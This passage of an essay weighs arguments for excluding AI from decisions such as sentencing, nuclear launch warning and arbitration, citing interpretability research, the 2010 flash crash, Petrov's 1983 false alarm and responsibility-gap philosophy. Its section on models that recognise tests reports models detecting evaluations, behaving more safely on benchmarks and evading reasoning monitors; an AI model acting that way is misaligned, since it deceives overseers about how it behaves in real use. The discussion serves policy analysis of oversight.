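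Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda was scathing about how little the pursuit of near-complete understanding had helped his team study models that recognise when they are being tested. The team succeeded by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another.

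Explanations can also be convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that several popular methods likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. A regulator who receives an explanation of a parole model could therefore ask what the same method produces for one with random settings.

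Some researchers are much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of one early image model, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% were easy to interpret. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finds that neurons in language models are predictable and can be described concisely.

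Shone and Dunlap (2026) give some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron they studied promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks confusing when judged by what activates it, but simple when judged by what it adds to the output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

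These results suggest that the parts of a network are more readable than many researchers had thought. But an engineer who can read the parts still has to work out how thousands of them combined to recommend against release. Shone and Dunlap confirm that even a single fact usually depends on many neurons. The complaint about mechanisms is therefore still justified for large models, but it could weaken within a few years.

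### Models that recognise tests

London's defence of black boxes relies on testing, and statistical inferences from tests assume that the tests resemble real use. A system that can distinguish tests from real use may behave well only in the tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars passed, and researchers became suspicious only after measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but a language model can learn similar behaviour in training.

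Recent models show increasing signs of recognising tests. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and found that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Although recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it, research summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier* found that models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work got safer scores on benchmarks, and that descriptions of monitors led models to evade them. A safer score may therefore reflect only what a model has learned about the test.

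Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More capable models can therefore be harder to assess, so progress in AI may strengthen the complaint about untested conditions before weakening it.

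Developers can make tests more like real use. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes work that measured misbehaviour more accurately by replaying real conversations and simulating deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on a simulated deployment, which used the company's own traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This approach works for tasks that produce plenty of ordinary records, but it would not help with nuclear warning, where the situation that matters has never occurred.

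The risk that a model will behave well only when it is being tested mainly concerns general-purpose models. A network that only reads scans receives the same kind of image in a trial as in a clinic and has learned nothing about evaluations, so it has no way to recognize a test and change its behavior. It may still fail when a hospital buys a different scanner.

### A sentencing table and a scan reader

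A table that sets prison terms for robbery might assign three points for a weapon and two for each previous conviction, with each point adding six months. An offender with a weapon and two previous convictions gets seven points and serves three and a half years. He can check the sum, and anyone can explain how the table works and predict its result in any future case.

Many people would object to letting a table set criminal sentences, even if the table were fully transparent. It would give the same sentence to a man who planned a robbery and to one whose brother threatened him into it. Adding a column for threats would deal with that case but not with the next unusual one. Some people would object even to a table with a thousand columns, because they think a person should consider the offender and be accountable for the sentence. None of these objections is about opacity, so anyone who wants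 to reserve sentencing for people only because AI is opaque would have to accept the table.

Suppose a neural network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina has outperformed specialists in large trials, but nobody can say exactly how it weighs the millions of pixels in each image. Many patients would accept it, and in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that screens for the disease without a doctor interpreting the images. A patient mostly wants to know whether her eyes are healthy, and a specialist can examine them if she doubts the result.

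Opacity counts most heavily against AI where nobody can check its answers independently, which explains much of the difference between diagnosing eye disease and sentencing. Eye disease is either present or not, whatever the reasons for reporting it, so testers can count an AI's mistakes. No later examination can show that three and a half years was the correct prison sentence. The reasons given for a sentence are therefore most of the evidence that it was right, and their absence is a serious loss.

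### How long an exclusion for opacity should last

Opacity can justify keeping a particular kind of system out of a function until it meets a stated condition. For decisions that require reasons, the condition could be that the stated reasons determine the output. A prison service could test this by changing one fact in copies of a prisoner's file. If a model advises against release and gives his violence in custody as the reason, but gives the same advice when the violence is removed from the file, that reason did not decide the case. Rudin's list of rules would already pass, so the exclusion should apply to models that fail the test rather than to all AI.

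For safety functions, the exclusion should end when assessors have adequate methods for verifying the network. Where the concern is untested conditions, regulators could permit AI in one set of conditions at a time, once its record in real use matches its record in tests. Nuclear warning may never meet that requirement, so the exclusion there could last indefinitely without anyone deciding to make it permanent.

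Nobody can sensibly set a date for the others. In late 2026, within a few weeks of each other, Cammarata announced that networks were already legible and Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had made explaining them completely a lower priority over the past year. A regulator should review the evidence regularly and approve a specific version of a model instead of a product name. If the next version is harder to monitor, the exclusion should apply again, even if that version is more accurate.

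## Speed as a reason for exclusion

People who don't understand how a machine works can still watch it and step in when it goes wrong, as long as they have time. The argument from speed is that institutions should keep AI out of any function in which it acts faster than people can notice and correct its errors.

People can step in only if the available time is at least as long as the required time. The available time runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which anyone can prevent the harm. The required time is how long a person needs to notice the sign, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out. An operator who needs twenty minutes can correct a faulty controller or do its job herself if a pressure vessel will burst in an hour, but not if it will burst in ten seconds.

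A short available time can therefore be a reason to distrust a machine, since nobody can correct its mistakes, but also a reason to use one, since people are too slow to do the job. Much depends on why the time is short. When a physical process sets the pace, excluding machines leaves nobody to act in time, whereas people may be able to slow the pace if the machines set it.

### Where events outrun people

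Nuclear regulators compare the two times explicitly. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically in any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA, 2021) has a similar rule for existing reactors, and expects at least one shutdown system to stop the chain reaction within four to six seconds.

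Suppose a pump fails and a spare must be running within 50 minutes of the alarm. Designers are not normally allowed to rely on operators to act in the first 30 minutes. If starting the spare takes 12 minutes, operators who begin at minute 30 finish at minute 42, eight minutes before the deadline. If they first need 40 minutes to diagnose the fault, they finish at minute 52, which is too late, and the designers should make the spare start automatically.

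The 30-minute figure is a design principle based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Designers can argue for less time where the task is simple, as it is for a crane driver who is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane.

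Operators may start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to cancel a correct automatic action. For that half hour, the regulators come close to excluding people from the function.

Drivers and sailors can have even less time. A driver going 50 kilometres an hour who takes a second and a half to react travels about 21 metres before braking. A missile flying just above the waves at slightly less than the speed of sound might reach a ship about 90 seconds after appearing over the horizon. Some cars have automatic braking and some ships have automatic guns because people may not react in time.

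A function that needs a machine doesn't necessarily need AI. A simple circuit can shut down a reactor, and a pressure switch can shut a valve, so engineers can exclude neural networks from these tasks and still automate them.

Leaving the decision to a person who has too little time can also lead to fatal mistakes. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* had a few minutes to identify an aircraft approaching from Iran. They mistook it for a fighter descending towards them and shot it down. It was an airliner with 290 people on board, and the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

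### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The collapse began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The times below come from the official report by two US regulators, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, and from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

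| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, pass about 27,000 contracts among themselves |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds |
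| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:51 | The selling program stops |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. But if fast traders sold the same contracts to each other a second time, the volume would double and the program would try to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active fast traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. The programs seem to have worked as designed, so testing each one separately might not have revealed the danger.

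The five-second pause was automatic. The exchange's computer triggers it when a cascade of orders would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through until an auction had set a new price. The exchange credited the pause with starting the recovery, in a statement reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). The exchange had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports the claim.

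Five seconds was too short for a person to work out what had gone wrong, but long enough for trading programs to respond, so the safeguard worked without anyone understanding the problem. Many shares kept falling after the E-mini had stabilised. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

Regulators responded with an industry-wide trial of circuit breakers, or automatic trading halts. In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly counts circuit breakers among the few things regulators could do to prevent another flash crash. The trial paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Under later rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops the whole American stock market for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020. These halts give people time to find out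 what is happening.

None of these rules bans trading programs. They let the programs trade quickly on ordinary days and allow more time to respond when prices move too far. When the machines themselves create the speed and someone has the authority to stop them all at once, a pause deals with the danger while sacrificing much less than an exclusion would.

### A nuclear warning, minute by minute

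Missiles launched from the other side of the world would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from a nearby submarine about 15, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). These flight times limit how long the president has to decide on a response. In the most urgent cases, officers might brief him for only 30 seconds and press him to decide within six minutes. The land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of his order.

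| Step | Missile from overseas | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the launch, assessing it and reaching the president | 18.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Briefing him | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| His decision | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that the president would have even less time, two to three minutes at best, because establishing that an attack is real takes up so much of the half hour.

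AI could in principle give the decision-maker more time. If software cut the assessment of an overseas launch from 18.5 minutes to 10, he would have 14.5 minutes to decide instead of six. But the extra minutes would help only if he could check the software's conclusion against independent information, such as the radar operators' own view.

The deadline also depends on policy. The president has to hurry only if he wants to launch the silo-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Submarines at sea could respond much later. Blair would therefore eliminate the silo-based missiles and the practice of launching on warning. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), would give the president the option to order a delayed response, which Winnefeld calls "decide under attack".

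Congress requested *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, in which Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) advise against giving up prompt launch. They argue that an enemy is less likely to attack if it can't count on destroying the missiles in their silos. They consider a massive launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely, because officers have identified every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. Those warnings include one in 1979, when someone loaded a simulated Soviet attack into the warning system, and a similar one in 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip.

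The dispute is mainly about whether prompt launch deters an attack, and excluding AI from the launch decision would not settle it. If a president has six minutes before the silos are hit, a law against letting a machine decide for him would not give him more time.

### What Petrov's judgment proves

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a Soviet early-warning bunker reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to army headquarters. He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that he had never been certain the alert was false, had put the odds at 50-50, and knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

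He doubted the alert because radar operators had seen no missiles and because it had passed 28 or 29 checks with suspicious ease. He also believed that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) attributes the alert to sunlight that clouds above an American missile base reflected into a satellite's sensors. This required a rare alignment of the sun, the base and the satellite. The Soviet Union had brought the satellite system into service only that year.

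Pavel Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), praises Petrov's judgment but rejects the frequent description of him as the man who saved the world. At least three more command centres would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet leaders would not have launched missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory. At most, they would have issued a preliminary command. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that this command only made it possible to transmit a launch order, which the forces could not physically carry out in normal peacetime conditions.

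The case proves that a person can use knowledge a computer lacks to catch an error the computer has missed, but it provides very little evidence of how often people do so. By the same reasoning as for failure-free tests of software, one success shows, with 95% confidence, only that officers recognise more than 5% of false alarms. Adding the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 raises that lower limit to about 37%.

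Even this calculation is generous, because if someone had misjudged one of these alarms, there might be no one left to count it. All three alarms were also false, so they don't show whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack. Petrov thought that his colleagues, who, unlike him, had only military training, would have reported an attack.

Programmers could now build some of Petrov's reasons into software, for example by requiring radar to confirm any satellite alert. They could not have added a rule for a problem nobody had thought of, which is a good argument for keeping someone like him in the bunker. But the Soviet Union also had a procedure that could protect against a mistake by the duty officer, whoever that was.

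### Rivals who automate

James Moor, the philosopher who defended computer decision making in 1979, was more worried about weapons by 1991. In *Computing and the Ring of Invisibility*, Moor and Endicott (1991) predicted that armed forces would find it "irresistible" to give computers more decisions, because computers react faster than people. Fighting might then accelerate beyond human control, much as computerised trading had amplified the 1987 stock market crash.

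Suppose two rival fleets each take ten minutes to decide whether to fire, and whichever fires first has a large advantage. If one fleet automates and cuts its time to one minute, the other can no longer safely take ten, so it will probably automate too. Neither fleet then has an advantage, and both have nine fewer minutes to recognise a false alarm. Both would have been safer if neither had automated, but holding back alone would have left either fleet at a disadvantage.

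A stock exchange can solve this problem because it can pause every trader at the same time. Nobody has that power over rival states, so they would need an agreement, and outsiders could hardly verify one that covered nuclear command.

A state can also give itself more time to decide by keeping forces that can survive an attack. According to Podvig, one Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet leaders therefore had less reason to act on a warning alone. In the 1980s they also discussed a mode in which a reserve command post would launch missiles automatically if the leadership had been destroyed. The idea lacked support and the system never operated that way, so states can sometimes resist the pressure to automate.

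That patience depended partly on the enemy's weapons. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, Soviet forces began preparing to retaliate before an attack was over, but only after the first explosions. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig cautions that this provision may be meant to keep opponents guessing.

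### Whether speed is a ground of its own

Speed becomes a serious objection when the harm is permanent, because people can neither catch an error in time nor undo it later. Speed by itself is seldom an objection. A spam filter sorts messages far faster than anyone could check them, but few people would ban it, because they can retrieve a lost message from the junk folder. The worst trades of the flash crash did less damage than they might have, because the exchanges could cancel them.

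Speed adds one problem of its own, because a fast system can make many errors before anyone notices. A system that makes 100 decisions a second and gets 1% of them wrong will make 600 errors in ten minutes. Even if each error is reversible, finding and undoing them all may take a lot of work. An institution can prevent this by limiting how many decisions the system makes before someone checks a sample.

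The argument from speed also depends on the machine's capability, since people would have nothing to correct in a machine that never erred. As long as machines do err, the argument supports a delay long enough for a person to understand and stop the action, which an institution can impose without excluding AI if events allow it. If events move too fast for that delay, a person couldn't do the job in time either. A rule that only a president may order a nuclear launch therefore needs another justification, such as the appeal to human conscience. To protect the president from a false alarm, the government would have to give him more than six minutes to decide.

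## Accountability as a reason for exclusion

People who want someone with a conscience to decide on a nuclear launch or a prison sentence usually also want someone to answer for the decision. China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from replacing judges for that reason. But someone can be accountable for a decision without having made it, as a ship's captain is for a collision that happens while she is asleep. Anyone who argues for exclusion on grounds of accountability therefore has to explain why a person must make the decision, and not just answer for the machine that makes it.

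Accountability can mean legal liability (someone has to pay for the harm or be punished), moral responsibility (someone deserves the blame), or a duty to give reasons (someone has to justify the decision to the person it affects). If software wrongly keeps a man in prison for a year, the state might compensate him even though no official did anything blameworthy, and he might never learn why it happened.

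Judges answer for their work mainly by giving reasons, which a higher court can reject. Legal liability has little to do with why people want human judges, because American judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this immunity to a judge who had approved a fifteen-year-old girl's sterilisation without a hearing.

### The responsibility gap

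A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person is fairly to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, and Robert Sparrow used the idea in 2007 to argue against autonomous weapons.

1. We can fairly blame someone for a harm only if she had enough knowledge of its cause and enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict or control.
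3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So machines that learn will cause some harms for which nobody is responsible.
5. Some acts, such as killing in war, are permissible only if someone is responsible for them.
6. So nobody should leave those acts to machines that learn.

Matthias stopped at the fourth step. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes the result as a dilemma in which society can either accept such harms or give up the machines and their benefits. Sparrow drew the fifth step from just war theory, and that step turns a worry about blame into a reason for exclusion.

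*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) supports the third step by arguing that holding something responsible makes sense only if we can imagine it feeling remorse and suffering punishment. We tell remorse from mere irritation partly by people's faces and voices, which a machine that looks like a filing cabinet lacks. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that this reasoning is controversial. Courts fine companies, which have no faces either, and Danaher mentions a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat some AI systems similarly. In practice, though, an AI system's owner would pay the fine.

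People can predict more than the second step assumes. Suppose a hospital buys software that misses one tumour in a hundred. The hospital's managers can't tell which patients will suffer, but they know that some will. If they chose the software over a better product to save money, they deserve blame for the extra missed tumours. The remaining gap covers only harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care, and human institutions already cause such harm.

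*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an accountability gap that can arise even when a weapon's creators understand it well. The programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. An army could close this gap by training its commanders better, without giving up the weapon.

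Legislators can also make whoever deploys a machine strictly liable, meaning that they must pay for harm regardless of fault. Nuclear operators already have this duty under international conventions. Strict liability would help victims of AI, who might otherwise struggle to prove fault. An article on AIhub explains that the usual method of connecting one actor's breach of duty to an injury assumes human agents, decisions made in sequence and traceable causes.

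Strict liability deals with only part of the gap, however. Danaher cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes having no one to pay compensation from having no one to blame or to give a public account. Compensation may be enough for a customer whom a bank wrongly refused a loan. If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, the family may want someone to admit wrongdoing, and strict liability requires payment without any such admission.

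The responsibility gap also shrinks as machines improve, and a machine that never did anything wrong would leave nothing for anyone to answer for. The gap is therefore a capability-dependent ground for exclusion.

### Tragic choices

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, who both need it. Whichever patient she saves, she fails the other, and Danaher doesn't think any calculation can remove that failure. He calls such choices tragic. The doctor can persuade herself that the choice was easy, live with the burden, or pass the choice and its burden to a colleague. If she passes the choice to a machine, the burden may be lighter for everyone. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worth a gap in responsibility.

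Kozlovski started from similar cases and drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that people should keep hard choices for themselves. Danaher's proposal also has a practical difficulty. If the hospital's board tells the software to save whoever has more years left to live, it has made the tragic choice for every future patient. Danaher concedes that some designs add to the burden of tragic choices. A lottery would also spare the doctor from having to choose, without any AI.

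His argument is still a good reply to anyone who thinks every responsibility gap is intolerable, but it applies less well to punishment. A shortage forces the doctor to fail someone, whereas a state chooses to imprison people, so it has less excuse for wanting nobody to bear the burden of that choice.

### Blame without control

Keeping a person in charge of an automated system does not guarantee that the right person takes the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator who had little control over the system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

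The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona partly fits her description. Uber relied on the car's safety driver for emergency braking but had not set up the car to warn the driver when she needed to brake. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and people are bad at watching for hours for something that almost never happens.

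A rule that a human must sign can therefore provide someone to blame without creating accountability. Suppose the parole board member who has three minutes for each prisoner approves a release, and the man then kills someone. The public can blame her, although she had little chance of noticing the software's mistake. By the first step of the responsibility gap argument, blaming her would be unfair. She can fairly answer for the decision only if she had the information, time, competence and freedom to make a different one.

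### Evaluations that nobody can check

Some philosophers offer grounds that are supposed to apply even to a machine that never erred. Robbins (2025), in *What machines shouldn’t do*, argues that people should not delegate evaluations to machines at all. He gives four reasons:

- nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates;
- evaluating requires moral agency, which machines lack;
- machines that evaluate could change people's values;
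- people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and current AI cannot supply them.

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) gives the example of software that analyses an image. He would allow it to report a man and a black bag, which are descriptions, but not to label the man "bad" or "suspicious", a word that partly describes him and partly condemns him. A person would decide whether the descriptions justify suspicion.

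Robbins (2025) develops the point about measurement in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*. A biopsy can show whether software was right to classify a mole as cancerous, but no similar test can show that software picked the best candidate for a job. Even if the person hired does well, someone the software rejected might have done better. A hiring committee therefore has to argue about its criteria.

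If nobody can count the errors in a set of prison sentences, nobody can verify that an AI judge makes none, which partly answers anyone who imagines a flawless one. The reason about missing considerations is weaker because it depends on how opaque the system is. Robbins himself recommends avoiding black-box models where people need to interpret the result.

Describing is also hard to separate from evaluating. Robbins suggests that software could label someone as "loitering" instead of "suspicious". But loitering usually means standing around without a good reason, and deciding what counts as a good reason takes judgement. In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on loitering that covered people who stayed in one place "with no apparent purpose", because the wording was too vague.

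Robbins' rule is also very broad, since even a program that recommends a good restaurant is making an evaluation. His argument works best where an evaluation has serious consequences and nobody can verify it, which is true of sentencing but not of reading scans.

### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that people are needed to catch machines' errors to "wear thin" as technology improves. They argue instead from democratic equality that people who make decisions in a democracy should also be subject to such decisions. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day stand trial herself, which gives her a reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I" that software lacks. They add that courts will be ready for robot judges once robots also stand trial as defendants.

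Real courts often fall short of the ideal of role reversal, in which judges could find themselves in the position of the people they judge. An immigration judge who is a citizen runs no risk of deportation, and a juvenile court judge can no longer be tried as a minor. If role reversal were essential, those judges shouldn't sit either. Role reversal may also matter only as a means to something else, such as restraining harsh punishment. Legislators who have to live under their own laws would still have a reason for restraint if AI applied those laws.

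In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) reply that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. Programmers could tell software to shorten one sentence in twenty, but that would be more like a discount than mercy, because nobody would have decided to spare a particular person. Their argument is plausible, but it does not require a person to impose every sentence. Presidents and governors already pardon prisoners they did not sentence. A state could let software set sentences and give people only the power to reduce them.

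### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that someone who faces life in prison, or whose insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for her life. In Susienka's view, an AI decision lacks this appreciation even when it is correct. Susienka regards the appreciation as part of respecting her as a person. This is a separate concern from having someone to blame for mistakes, because it would matter even if human experts agreed with the AI every time.

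She also thinks delegation harms the people who delegate, because it weakens their ability to take responsibility for themselves and their society. She concludes that people have a right to have a human make some of the decisions that matter most to them, and would let public debate determine which.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, also objects to AI judges that reach the right decision. Even if a system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations with features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection resembles Weizenbaum's complaint about the bases on which computers decide.

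Respecting defendants in this way could mean convicting more innocent people. Suppose human judges wrongly convict two in every hundred innocent defendants and an AI convicts one. Out of 10,000 innocent defendants, 100 more would go to prison so that all of them could have a human decision. Many would surely rather be acquitted by an AI than convicted by a human. The argument from respect is therefore stronger for sentencing, where nobody can count the errors, than for verdicts.

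Human judges do not always bear the moral weight of their decisions either. Most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, and a judge may accept one within minutes. Reserving that decision for a person shows the defendant little respect if the judge is not paying attention, so Susienka's argument supports smaller caseloads as well as limits on AI.

### The case for AI judges

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) would assess judges by their work. He imagines software that regularly writes better legal briefs than human lawyers and could then write judicial opinions too. He thinks society should in principle accept it as a judge if its opinions regularly won competitions against those of human judges and its developers could protect it from hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes him as saying it would be hard to justify preferring "judges who are proven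 to produce a worse work product".

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new democracy in which elected legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. People can ask the model for an opinion before they act. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a law, have to welcome such a system. His example is also an answer to part of the argument from authority, since people would still decide what the law should be.

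Volokh's test has a weakness, though. Software that wins competitions between lawyers can argue persuasively for either side, so a persuasive opinion is poor evidence that the right side won.

Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran come closer to measuring correctness by giving language models cases that US federal judges had decided in earlier studies. In the first (2025), GPT-4o ruled on an appeal in a simulated war crimes case that 31 judges had considered. Posner and Saran varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. In the second (2026), GPT-5 had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. It gave the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 judges did so 52% of the time.

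These results count against the view that judges apply the law more faithfully than machines. Some of the judges may have deliberately departed from the law to reach a fairer result, but that is a weak justification in the war crimes case if they were responding to how likeable the defendant seemed. The experiments do not cover sentencing, which usually has no single correct answer to compare decisions with.

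The public may still be reluctant to accept AI judges. In experiments with about 6,000 Americans, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer. The difference shrank when the AI judge offered a hearing and gave a decision they could understand. So people partly wanted a chance to speak and a reason for the result, which an AI judge might provide.

### Work that contractors may not do

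The US government already reserves some work for its own employees, however skilled outsiders may be. A 1998 law on federal activities defines an "inherently governmental function" as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. For example, a private firm of former prosecutors may not take charge of federal prosecutions.

A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy gives agencies two tests for whether a function is inherently governmental. A function qualifies if it exercises sovereign power, as commanding troops does, or if it involves discretion that commits the government to one course of action when existing policy leaves several open.

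The test of sovereign power applies fairly well to AI because it depends on the function, not on who performs it. The test of discretion is harder to apply. An official who reads a detailed policy might think it leaves little to decide, but software that applies the policy to a million people has to interpret every unclear word. An agency could therefore hand over a lot of discretion without noticing. The policy letter includes a useful safeguard that lets contractors advise officials only if the officials can still develop and consider other options.

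The reason for the rule is harder to apply to AI. The rule rests on authority, because officials answer to an elected government while contractors also answer to their owners. It can't rest on the responsibility gap or on the need for someone to bear the moral weight, since contractors are people who can feel remorse, go to prison and understand what a sentence means to a prisoner. An agency that built its own AI would have less reason to worry about divided loyalty than one that rented a model from a company. The rule is therefore a good precedent for excluding candidates regardless of skill, but not for requiring the decision-maker to be human.

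### Sentencing and arbitration

These arguments have very different force when a court sentences an offender and when two companies choose an AI to settle a dispute.

| Argument | Criminal sentencing | AI arbitration that both sides chose |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody to pay compensation | Weak, because the state can pay | Weak, because the contract can say who pays |
| Nobody to blame | Moderate, because a wrong sentence is a serious harm | Weak, because both sides accepted the risk |
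| Nobody can check the evaluation | Strong | Moderate, because some disputes turn on facts that people can check |
| The judge could never be a defendant | Moderate, because many judges run little risk | Weak, because the arbitrator's power comes from the parties |
| Nobody bears the moral weight | Strong | Weak, because little is at stake for anyone's life |
| Nobody with authority decides | Strong, because the state is using force | Weak, because consent provides the authority |

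The case for allowing only people to impose prison sentences is strong because several independent arguments support it, and two of them, respect and authority, do not depend on how capable the machine is. The case does not extend to every penalty. Many countries issue speeding fines automatically from camera evidence, and few drivers complain that no person took moral responsibility for a small fine.

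An offender might want an AI to sentence him, for instance because the local judge is known to be harsh. American defendants can often give up their right to a jury, so perhaps they could also give up a right to a human judge. But the argument from authority would still apply, because the public also has an interest in who uses the state's power to punish. The harm Susienka sees in delegating would also remain.

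Arbitration is private judging by agreement. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides argue only in writing. The software drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it and makes it final. If two building companies agreed to leave out the human to get a quick, cheap answer about a late delivery, it is hard to see whom they would wrong. A court might later have to use some public power to enforce the decision, but it could check for fraud first.

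The US policy letter also leaves arbitration out of its list of inherently governmental functions. French law allows only natural persons to act as arbitrators in domestic cases. Accountability doesn't justify applying that rule to two companies that knowingly choose an AI arbitrator.

Consent has to be real, however, and a consumer who accepts forty pages of terms to play a game has not meaningfully chosen an arbitrator. In 2025 a customer of the games company Valve asked a federal court in California to set aside an award, alleging that the arbitrator had relied on AI to decide the case. If he was right, he did not get the human decision he had agreed to.

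### The dispute of November 2026

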